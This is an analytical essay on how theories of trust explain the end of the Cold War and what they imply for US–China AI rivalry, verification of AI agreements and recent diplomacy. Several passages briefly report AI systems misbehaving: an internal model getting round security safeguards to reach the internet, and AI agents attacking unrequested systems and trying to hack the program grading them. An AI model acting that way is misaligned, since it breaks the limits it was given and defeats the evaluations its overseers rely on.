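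Some of the domestic changes were weak signals, though. Jewish emigration had fallen to about 1,000 in 1986 and then rose so fast that the CIA called the shift "remarkable". But a greedy government that needed trade might well have let these people go, because Congress had tied normal tariffs to emigration since 1975. Shevardnadze also invited Shultz to give him a list of people who wanted to leave. Both facts weaken the claim, made by supporters of the domestic argument, that the value of emigration to Moscow depended little on American behaviour. The elections of 1989 are much better evidence, because they reduced the party's control and offered no obvious reward from abroad.

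Dates alone can't show which account is right, because so much happened at once. Between May and December 1988, the Soviet Union began leaving Afghanistan, reformed its political system and announced the troop cuts. Anyone who changed his mind that year did so soon after all three kinds of evidence. Officials' stated reasons help a little, but they are mixed. The CIA analyst stressed domestic politics. According to Yarhi-Milo's research, Reagan cited the missile treaty, Afghanistan, the reforms and his own meetings.

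### Bush's policy review

Bush and Reagan had lunch with Gorbachev on Governors Island, in New York harbour, just after Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations. Gorbachev told Bush there was no need to be suspicious. Reagan said his country was on Gorbachev's side over the reforms. Bush said he wanted to build on what Reagan and Gorbachev had achieved but needed time to work out his policy.

Bush took most of a year to settle his policy toward Moscow. On 22 January 1989 his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that Gorbachev was interested in "making trouble within the Western alliance" and saw a peace offensive as the best way to do it. In February Bush told Congress that prudence required a review of policy, and his administration slowed the arms talks while it carried one out. In a speech in Texas in May, he said that Moscow had to earn a new relationship, not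 just declare one, because it had promised one before and then returned to militarism. In the directive that came out of the review, signed on 22 September, the administration asked for fundamental changes in Soviet forces and institutions that Moscow could reverse only "at great cost, economically and politically". This was a request for a costly signal, in nearly the terms Kydd uses, although Gorbachev had sent one of the largest on record nine months earlier.

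Bowen argues that Bush and Scowcroft correctly understood the troop cuts as an attempt at reassurance, but thought Gorbachev had taken so much risk that hardliners might remove him and reverse his policies. Bush also regarded Reagan's faith in personal connections as a weakness, and Scowcroft worried that Gorbachev had charmed Reagan's team into neglecting American interests.

Kydd's basic model gives each state one fixed type, so it leaves out the possibility that a sincere leader may fall from power. Suppose Bush was 90 per cent sure that Gorbachev was security-seeking and thought he had a 60 per cent chance of surviving in office. If Bush saw only a 15 per cent chance that a successor would be security-seeking, his confidence in the Soviet Union as a future partner would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 60 per cent. Now suppose the troop cuts raise his confidence in Gorbachev to 98 per cent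 but, by angering the generals, lower Gorbachev's chance of survival to 50 per cent. Bush's confidence in the country then falls to about 57 per cent, even though he is more certain of Gorbachev's intentions.

This makes a rationalist reading of the pause tenable, and the coup attempt of August 1991 showed that the worry was sensible. It also fits Haas's two conditions, since someone can be convinced of a leader's values and still want to see institutions that would outlast him. But it doesn't excuse Scowcroft's remark about making trouble, which concerned Gorbachev's own motives. Bowen also finds that officials argued both that Moscow was cutting its forces to save money for the civilian economy and that it was cutting them to modernise the army. Either claim may have been partly true, but together they let a sceptic dismiss almost any cut, which is the habit Larson describes.

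The pause looks more like a delay of some months than a missed opportunity in Larson's sense. Gorbachev went on making concessions through 1989, and the two countries signed treaties on conventional forces in 1990 and on long-range nuclear weapons in 1991. However, a nuclear treaty signed in 1989 would have come when Gorbachev was much stronger at home.

The interpersonal account best predicted the pause, because Reagan's trust in Gorbachev did not pass to Bush. Its fit with later events is less clear. Bush had met Gorbachev several times before 1989, and Bowen finds no sign that the Governors Island meeting changed his assessment. Bowen dates the change to Malta, where talking to Gorbachev reassured Bush that the Soviet Union would probably not use force in Eastern Europe or to stop German unification.

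The Berlin Wall had opened only three weeks before the Malta summit, so the effects of the conversation there and of outside events are hard to separate. The planning papers help slightly. On 29 and 30 November, Secretary of State James Baker wanted only to probe Gorbachev's thinking at Malta, and Scowcroft wanted "to put a damper on expectations". If events alone had convinced them, one might expect the papers to show it. But officials also write cautious papers before a summit to keep a president from giving things away. Bush had suggested the meeting in July, so he had apparently begun to soften before either the wall opened or the summit took place.

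### The case for economic decline

All of this explains American beliefs better than it explains Soviet conduct. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that Gorbachev retreated mainly because his country could no longer afford to compete. Soviet growth had slowed since the 1960s and fell sharply from the mid-1970s. In the decade to 1985, the American economy grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Britain's growth had lagged behind Germany's by less than that before 1914, and Britain had reorganised its foreign policy in response. The Soviet economy had also never exceeded 57 per cent of the size of the American one, even on a CIA estimate that many economists think too generous.

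Defence took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output, and the share was rising. Subsidies to Eastern Europe were becoming a serious burden. Western companies were spreading research and production across borders, particularly in electronics and other fields with military uses, but the Soviet Union had no part in this. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than 8 million. Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1986 that if a new round of the arms race began, "we will lose it, because we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

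Brooks and Wohlforth's most useful evidence concerns the hardliners. If new ideas alone had caused the retreat, officials who rejected those ideas should have fought it. Many resisted particular concessions, but few had an alternative to the general policy. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, told Shultz in December 1987 that his country had made "such a lopsided deal on INF" because it was in trouble. After Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations, the Politburo considered publishing the true cost of defence to win support for the cuts. He refused, arguing that people who knew the cost would think the cuts absurdly small.

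The timing of Gorbachev's policy changes only partly fits an economic explanation. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that he at first planned higher military spending for 1986–90 and escalated the war in Afghanistan to try to win it. In their account, his foreign policy became radical only in 1988, after he had tried and failed to speed up the economy. The budget deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of GDP in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988. But the Politburo had decided by November 1986 to leave Afghanistan within two years, Sakharov returned from internal exile the next month, and Gorbachev made his main concessions on medium-range missiles during 1987.

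English argues in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that Brooks and Wohlforth favour material causes and exclude others, above all the influence of the "new thinkers", the reformers who wanted a different relationship with the West. The behaviour of earlier Soviet leaders supports him. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko all knew that the economy was slowing, and Brezhnev's Politburo privately ruled out invading Poland in 1980–81 because it could not afford to. Yet they kept the old policy and tried to limit its cost. North Korea's government has since endured far worse poverty without making peace with its rivals.

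Brooks and Wohlforth allow that ideas had some effect. But they argue that the conservatives' economic plans would have cut the burden of empire even more, and that new ideas caught on in Moscow because the economic evidence supported them. Their argument is persuasive on why Moscow wanted to save money, but less so on how it retreated, since a poor government can cut its army without freeing its dissidents or holding elections. Kramer, in *Ideology and the Cold War*, doubts that even fully open archives would vindicate either a realist or an ideological reading, and his doubt seems right for this dispute too.

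If economic decline drove the Soviet concessions, they should also have been less reassuring. Suppose an American official thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the Soviet Union was a security-seeking state, and then saw five concessions that any such state would have made. If 60 per cent of greedy states would have made each one, his estimate should have risen to about 85 per cent. If economic decline raised that share to 90 per cent, his estimate should have reached only about 42 per cent. Even that figure is too high, because it treats the five concessions as separate pieces of evidence when one budget crisis could have produced them all. So the stronger Brooks and Wohlforth's explanation is, the more reasonable Scowcroft's caution becomes. Some of the analysts behind a 1989 intelligence estimate shared this caution, believing that Moscow was looking for a breathing space.

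Reagan's officials also knew about the Soviet Union's economic weakness. Frank Carlucci, then his national security adviser, remarked before the Washington summit of 1987 that the Soviets needed more from the Americans than the Americans needed from them. The officials used this weakness to bargain hard, but several of them came to trust Gorbachev anyway. Either they were too easily reassured or they saw changes that economic weakness did not explain, most likely the political reforms.

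### Germany and the Kurile Islands

Wohlforth, whom Bowen quotes, was struck by how many unprecedented gestures it took to reduce American uncertainty about Soviet intentions and how few it took to reduce Gorbachev's uncertainty about American ones. Western leaders did encourage the reforms, and Shultz's talks with Gorbachev about economics in 1987 helped persuade Gorbachev's circle that a fiercely anti-communist administration wanted the reforms to succeed. But these were small gestures compared with the Soviet cut of half a million troops. Perhaps the Soviet Union, as the weaker side, could not wait for better evidence, or perhaps Gorbachev was more willing to trust.

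In *Power, interests and trust*, Forsberg (1999) argues that trust independently influenced Soviet policy. He defines trust more loosely than Kydd does, as partly a feeling about another's goodwill that people develop by talking and that then resists contrary evidence. He tests this idea by comparing two disputes. In 1990 Gorbachev allowed Germany to unite inside NATO, which almost nobody had expected. But he refused to return the Kurile Islands, which Soviet forces had taken from Japan in 1945. Germany mattered far more to Soviet security than the islands did, and Japan could offer at least as much money. Forsberg reasons that if weakness or economic interest had decided both cases, Gorbachev should have been more willing to settle with Japan.

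Forsberg's answer is that Gorbachev had come to trust the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. The relationship had started badly when Kohl compared Gorbachev to Goebbels in 1986. It improved in June 1989, when they met in Bonn and Kohl agreed to Gorbachev's request for help if the reforms ran into trouble. After the wall opened, Kohl sent food and arranged a large loan. When Kohl published a ten-point plan for unification in November 1989 without warning Gorbachev, Gorbachev was furious and called it a diktat. Forsberg thinks he was angrier about the lack of warning than about the plan. Japan, by contrast, wanted a commitment on the islands before it would discuss wider co-operation, which gave Japan and the Soviet Union little chance to build similar trust.

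The decisive exchange on NATO came in Washington at the end of May 1990, when Bush asked Gorbachev whether a united Germany had the right to choose its own alliances. Gorbachev agreed that it did, which surprised his own advisers. According to Forsberg, no threat or promise accompanied the question. American and West German officials thought at the time that Gorbachev still had leverage. He could have made Germans choose between unity and NATO, and Kohl later said that an offer of unity in exchange for neutrality would have had "fatal consequences".

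The comparison is ingenious, but the two cases differ in too many other ways. East Germany was collapsing whatever Gorbachev did, while nothing on the islands forced him to decide. Unlike East Germany, the islands were Soviet territory with Soviet inhabitants. Gorbachev was also much weaker at home when he visited Tokyo in April 1991 than he had been a year earlier. Forsberg replies that the difference in timing shouldn't have mattered if Gorbachev was guided by justice, but that is an answer only for people who think he was.

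In Forsberg's account, the growth of trust also looks more calculating than his definition suggests. Gorbachev tested Kohl, asked other leaders about him and watched whether he kept his promises, all of which fits Kydd's theory. Forsberg makes a good case that Soviet weakness alone didn't dictate the terms of German unification, but his argument that the trust involved went beyond evidence is weaker.

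### Which evidence favours which account

The pause of 1989 is the best evidence for choosing between the accounts. A simple version of Kydd's theory, in which Washington has one estimate of Moscow's trustworthiness that rises with each Soviet concession, can't easily explain why the estimate fell when the president changed, even though nothing had gone wrong. A version in which leaders can start from different estimates and worry about who will succeed Gorbachev explains the pause fairly well. Wheeler's account explains it without additions but has trouble explaining the meetings that left Bush unmoved.

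Larson's account works best for the beginning and end of the period, when Washington dismissed the 1985 Soviet nuclear test moratorium and when officials discounted the troop cuts after 1988. Weinberger is the clearest example of the bias she describes. Her account explains the middle years less well, because Reagan and Shultz both began with a hostile view of Moscow but changed their minds before Gorbachev made his largest concessions.

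Much of the remaining evidence fits more than one account. Soviet restraint in Eastern Europe should have reassured almost anyone, however they formed their beliefs. Reagan's change of mind by mid-1988 followed concessions, reforms and summits so closely that it isn't evidence for any one account alone. Haas's finding about domestic reform equally supports a broad version of Kydd's theory and the older idea that liberal states trust each other.

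Economic decline probably explains better than any theory of trust why a Soviet leader had to retreat in the 1980s, but it doesn't explain why Americans believed the retreat would last. The rationalist account of that belief fits more of the evidence that can be dated than its rivals do, provided that domestic reforms count as signals and that trust in a leader is treated as separate from trust in his state.

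## How far does the US–Soviet case resemble US–China rivalry over AI?

Americans who came to trust Gorbachev could point to things they had seen, such as troops leaving Afghanistan and dissidents coming home. A government that slowed its AI programme would have much less to show its rival. Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons usually start from differences like this one.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even when it doesn't supply a policy to copy. It can provide concepts, warn of what fails, or show that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. Theories of trust mostly provide concepts. They require two governments that doubt each other's motives and could each gain or lose from the other's restraint, whatever the weapon.

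### What the two rivalries share

The United States and China fit that description well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not obviously seem, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They warn that it may start trying if it decides the Americans are racing, which is what the spiral model would predict.

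Fear of falling behind is also much like it was in 1949. Rendall and colleagues quote three analysts who warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than trail a rival. Advocates of the hydrogen bomb likewise thought a Soviet lead would be worse than anything the weapon itself might bring. And the US and Chinese governments both have a vital interest in avoiding a race that could end in war or in AI that nobody controls.

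In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) defend the nuclear precedent as the fullest record of hostile superpowers building agreements that each could verify. That record covers only one rivalry. Fujimoto and Benz also report three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023: private companies lead AI development, the technology is digital, and it changes much faster than nuclear weapons did.

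### Missiles can be counted

A missile has one main purpose, but a company can use the same AI chips to serve customers, make its models safer or train a more powerful model. A state that limits AI therefore gives up economic growth as well as military strength. Giving up both would make its restraint more convincing, but it also gives a peaceful state more reason to refuse limits.

The many uses of AI also make it harder to say what counts as cooperation. Kydd's model fitted the 1970s poorly because the superpowers disagreed about which acts broke their promises, and the US and China could disagree in the same way about almost any new data centre. This weakens Kydd's rationalist account. It strengthens Larson's, because people who already distrust a rival can most easily assume the worst when the evidence is ambiguous. Wheeler's account is largely unaffected, since it concerns what leaders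 learn about each other.

Even when the two sides agree on what restraint means, they may be unable to verify it. Inspectors under the INF Treaty used neutron measurements to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no comparable physical test for whether an AI system will cause harm.

A reassuring step can fail to build enough trust for cooperation if the other side can't see clearly whether it was taken. In the earlier example, a step that 20 per cent of greedy states would copy raised trust from 0.30 to 0.68. Now suppose the step is pausing an AI programme, and the observer sees only whether the rival *appears* to have paused. A state that has paused appears to have done so 90 per cent of the time, and a state that hasn't paused appears to have done so 60 per cent of the time. An apparent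 pause then raises trust only to about 0.37, below the 0.45 needed for cooperation.

Closer inspection would help, but it may expose secrets. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) recounts Coe and Vaynman's 2020 argument that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can itself threaten security. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have applied similar reasoning to technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more that is unrelated to the treaty when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions hold for AI, so Khrushchev's 1963 objection to inspectors would apply at least as strongly to an AI laboratory.

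### What inspectors could and could not learn

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how the American and Chinese governments might check on each other. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) covers what could stop such checks from working. The table combines their findings.

| What a government wants to know | How it could check | What could escape |
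|---|---|---|
| **Where the rival's AI chips are** | Inspectors count chips and install cameras, or the chips report their own location | Smuggled chips, and chips at closed military sites |
| **Whether a known data centre is training a large model** | Re-running samples of its work on computers both sides trust, or restricting the flow of data between groups of chips | Training split among many small sites |
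| **Whether the model being tested is the one in use** | Secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved | Dangers that the tests don't measure |
| **Whether the rival has a secret research programme** | Interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers | Classified state programmes |
| **Whether the rival has deleted a dangerous model** | No reliable method | Any hidden copy |

Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the more technical methods would first need years of research. They thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology, but governments with secrets are most reluctant to grant that access.

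A limit on computing power would constrain AI less each year as researchers find ways to do more with less, whereas the INF Treaty's range limits meant the same thing in 1991 as in 1987. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years at the slower rate and 25 at the faster one, and no inspectorate could find every group of 25 chips. A treaty would therefore probably have to restrict some research too, which is harder to check than hardware.

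If neither side trusted the monitoring, both could switch off their chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it. This would be easy to see and very expensive, so it is the closest AI equivalent to destroying a missile, although a government can switch chips back on.

Gan shows that an agreement that works at first may later stop working. In his model, two countries pause AI development, and the one six months behind could secretly continue. Companies keep installing chips for ordinary business during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more computing power and needs less time to reach the leader's level. With his illustrative numbers, catching up takes 12 months if the cheating begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins after a year and 5.7 months if it begins after two years. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

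Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and both race. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then about 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or 2.5, the same as from keeping the pause. As the time for catching up shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive to keep the chance that high, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a longer pause of five years.

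Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction of the trend matters more than the dates. He also counts only the money spent on monitoring and leaves out the secrets inspectors might learn, so the real limit could come sooner.

Both countries in this model are greedy by Kydd's definition, because each would rather cheat than keep the pause if nobody noticed. The 18.9 months is therefore how long cooperation could last in the model without trust. Two security-seeking states would not want to cheat, so they could manage with weaker monitoring if each was sure enough that the other was security-seeking too. Poor observability makes trust more valuable in a long agreement, but it also removes much of the evidence that Kydd expects to build trust.

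### A pause that no government ordered

Khrushchev and Kennedy could each order a halt to nuclear tests, whereas companies make many of the decisions about AI that a rival government would want to interpret. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, announced that it was delaying the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment with human intentions, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

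Amodei called the six-week training delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But other research at Anthropic continued, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

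Officials in Beijing could learn very little about the American government from Anthropic's delay, mainly because Washington didn't choose it. The company might have done the same under a security-seeking government or a greedy one. Suppose the chance of such a delay were 50 per cent under a security-seeking government and 45 per cent under a greedy one. Officials who had put the probability that the United States was security-seeking at 0.30 should then raise it to 0.32. The chance is slightly lower under a greedy government because a government determined to win a race might have pressed the company to keep going.

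Chinese officials would also have trouble confirming that the training had stopped. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and called this the key step in making such commitments verifiable. That may satisfy American regulators, but a suspicious foreign government would also have to trust the evaluators.

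Amodei did not present the delay as an offer to China either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he has called for coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. He also asks for three bills in that essay, one of them on chip security, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wanted to slow down at home while holding China back.

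Anthropic's delay is better evidence about the company, and perhaps about the industry. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Two leading American companies had accepted some competitive disadvantage for safety within three months. This makes it more believable that Washington could impose limits at home if it wanted to.

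A law would be closer to a signal from the state. Like the domestic reforms discussed earlier, limits on AI might be worth adopting whatever the rival did, if their main purpose was to stop American companies losing control of their systems. But if being exploited would do ten times as much harm as in the earlier example, the share of the benefit that must come regardless of what the rival does rises from 45 to 89 per cent. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development partly to "signal seriousness to China". A pause would be a strong signal because a state bent on superiority would be very reluctant to make one, but Washington would have to believe that the risk was acceptable.

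Companies can damage trust as well. Rendall and colleagues cite research that attributes the story of a race with China almost entirely to people and organisations connected with the United States, with much of the lobbying coming from the technology industry. Some people who promote this story may believe it, while others may exaggerate the threat, and Larson's theory applies better to the first group.

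The role of firms weakens the simplest rationalist account, in which a state's actions reveal its motives. It adds to the sources of suspicion that Larson's account can draw on. It also complicates Wheeler's account, because two presidents could trust each other completely and still be unable to guarantee what their companies will build. Vajpayee faced a similar problem with Sharif, who could not guarantee what the Pakistani army would do, although a government that passes the necessary laws has more control over a company than Sharif had over his generals.

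### Months instead of years

Reagan and Gorbachev needed two years and three summits to reach the INF Treaty. AI can change enough in about that time to make an agreement's limits obsolete. ABC News reports that outside researchers recently estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year earlier.

Fast change most harms the remedy that Kydd and Larson share, in which rivals start with small steps and let trust build. By the time a government has learned from the first step, the next one may involve a much more powerful technology. What it learned about the rival's motives may still be true, but the temptation to cheat will have grown. Fast change is also a problem for the bonds between leaders that Wheeler describes, even though a new AI model doesn't make one leader's opinion of another out of date. His only clear case of such a bond took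 years to form, and a leader who was trustworthy when AI offered a small military advantage may face a very different choice when it offers a large one.

Relative power is shifting too. China is not in the kind of economic decline that pushed Gorbachev to retreat, so there is no comparable economic reason to expect it to make concessions on his scale. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right about how much Soviet decline mattered, the end of the Cold War is a poor guide to how trust might grow between two strong states.

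A concession from a strong state would be more informative in one respect, because the state would not have made it out of weakness. But a state that expects to grow stronger has a reason to behave well now and cheat later, as Yoder argues. China might suspect this of an American government close to a breakthrough, and Americans might suspect it of a China that was catching up. The shift in power therefore weakens the optimistic version of Kydd's theory but does not affect its logic.

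Near equality creates other difficulties. In Gan's model, a country that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Rendall and colleagues add that the two sides may disagree about who is ahead, because AI is hard to measure. Even if neither government had misjudged the other's motives, both could then enter a confrontation expecting to win, a problem that the three accounts of trust do little to address.

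### Trade and chips

The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, but the American and Chinese economies depend on each other. This gives each government a reason to protect the relationship, which is enough for trust in Hardin's sense. It also makes cooperation weaker evidence of trustworthiness in Kydd's sense, since even a greedy state would cooperate to keep its markets. Trade matters to Wheeler's account only if it gives leaders more occasions to meet.

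Chips are an example of both sides of this dependence. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. But a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and the two countries could end up at war over it.

A shared supply chain also makes verification easier. Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch. If each country built its own supply chain to protect itself, this advantage would shrink. The result would be a security dilemma in which each side also knew less about the other.

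### Dangers that neither rival intends

Nuclear weapons could go off by accident, but they had no goals of their own. In his September essay, Amodei described an incident at OpenAI in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet.

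Danger of this kind can change what a state wants. Gan assumes a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one races alone and 40 per cent if both race. If the risk when one races alone rises above 34 per cent, successful cheating is worth less than the payoff of 2.5 that each country gets from a joint pause, because the cheat is too likely to perish along with everyone else. Both countries are then security-seeking in Kydd's sense, even though only their beliefs about the technology have changed and their ambitions are the same.

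The two countries would still have a trust problem. If one country racing alone is as dangerous as two, a country that races while its rival pauses gets a payoff of 2.2. A country that pauses while its rival races gets only 0.4, less than the 1.0 it would get by racing too. Before pausing, each would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the other would pause. Each most needs to know whether the other government really believes that AI is dangerous.

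This difference strengthens the rationalist account, because it adds a kind of evidence that the Cold War mostly lacked. A government that restricts its own companies or pays for safety research reveals something about its fears. The difference also makes possible a missed opportunity in Larson's sense, in which both governments fear AI and each thinks the other does not. Leaders might be able to correct that mistake by meeting in person. But Hatz reports that there is no consensus about the risks of AI comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima, so a government that thinks the other is unafraid may be right.

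Third parties can give rivals a reason to cooperate, but they can also provoke conflict between them. According to research that Hatz reviews, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop other countries getting nuclear weapons once the two were vulnerable to each other. The United States and China have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. But a criminal group using AI, or a runaway AI system, could attack American computers and leave traces pointing to China, and the United States could then retaliate for something China had not done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of repeated dealings shows how even rare mistakes of this sort can keep a conflict going.

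A rival may also lose control of its own AI through carelessness, even if it has no wish to exploit the other side's restraint. The three accounts largely leave out this problem because they are about whether a rival wants to exploit restraint. Wheeler and his colleagues come closest to addressing it when they distinguish doubts about a partner's intentions from doubts about its capacity to keep promises. Sharing safety methods would reduce the danger, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found in a study of American help with nuclear safety, which Hatz summarises, that sharing the more complex technologies took a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

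## What does each account predict for US–China AI relations?

The United States and China have begun to discuss sharing AI safety methods. On 10 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held their third summit of the year.

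### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that experts from their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and compared their approaches to AI safety, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The two sides announced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame mismatched delegations. They write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade.

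In November 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated only over when and how to announce their positions. The talks then stopped, and the second round of the Geneva dialogue never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in early 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

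Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

The new dialogue has met at least once. Its first session took place during trade talks in the United States that September, according to a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After meeting the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*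 (2026).

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and puts the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text uses "AI" and "in November". The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not use the term, and adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

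The two presidents disagreed in public about limits on AI. On the morning of 24 September Trump posted that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always develop under human control.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The next day Bessent told an interviewer that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of the understanding, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only major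 operations. A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi calls for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control.

The next round of the AI dialogue was still due two days before the summit, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There seems to be no public report that the round took place that month.

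The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that Washington presented stability as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity", but it may not stay useful. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar ambiguity in the Basic Principles of 1972 and later accused each other of breaking them.

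### Chip controls as signals

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The Fudan analysts had written in May that chips were the most "readily verifiable test" of each side's sincerity in the AI talks, so by their standard the new restrictions counted against Washington.

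How much Beijing should infer from the restrictions depends on why it thinks a government would impose them. Suppose Chinese officials see a 30 per cent chance that the United States is security-seeking, and think 90 per cent of greedy governments would have tightened the rules. If they think 60 per cent of security-seeking governments would have done the same out of fear, their estimate that the United States is security-seeking falls to about 22 per cent. If they can't imagine that anyone is afraid of China, and so think only 10 per cent of security-seeking governments would have tightened the rules, it falls below 5 per cent.

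Washington had defensive and domestic reasons. Bessent said people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Nvidia's chief executive had also just resigned over a scandal about an alleged Chinese spy. But a government determined to dominate would have cited the same reasons.

The two sides also disagree about why most of an approved sale of Nvidia chips to China did not go through. Around the time of the Beijing summit, the United States allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chips each. Trump said that China had not gone ahead because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan analysts blamed the American conditions, which gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. They said this had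 heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. But they acknowledged that China had strategic reasons to hold back, since its own AI chips made up more than 41 per cent of domestic shipments in 2025. Both explanations are probably partly right.

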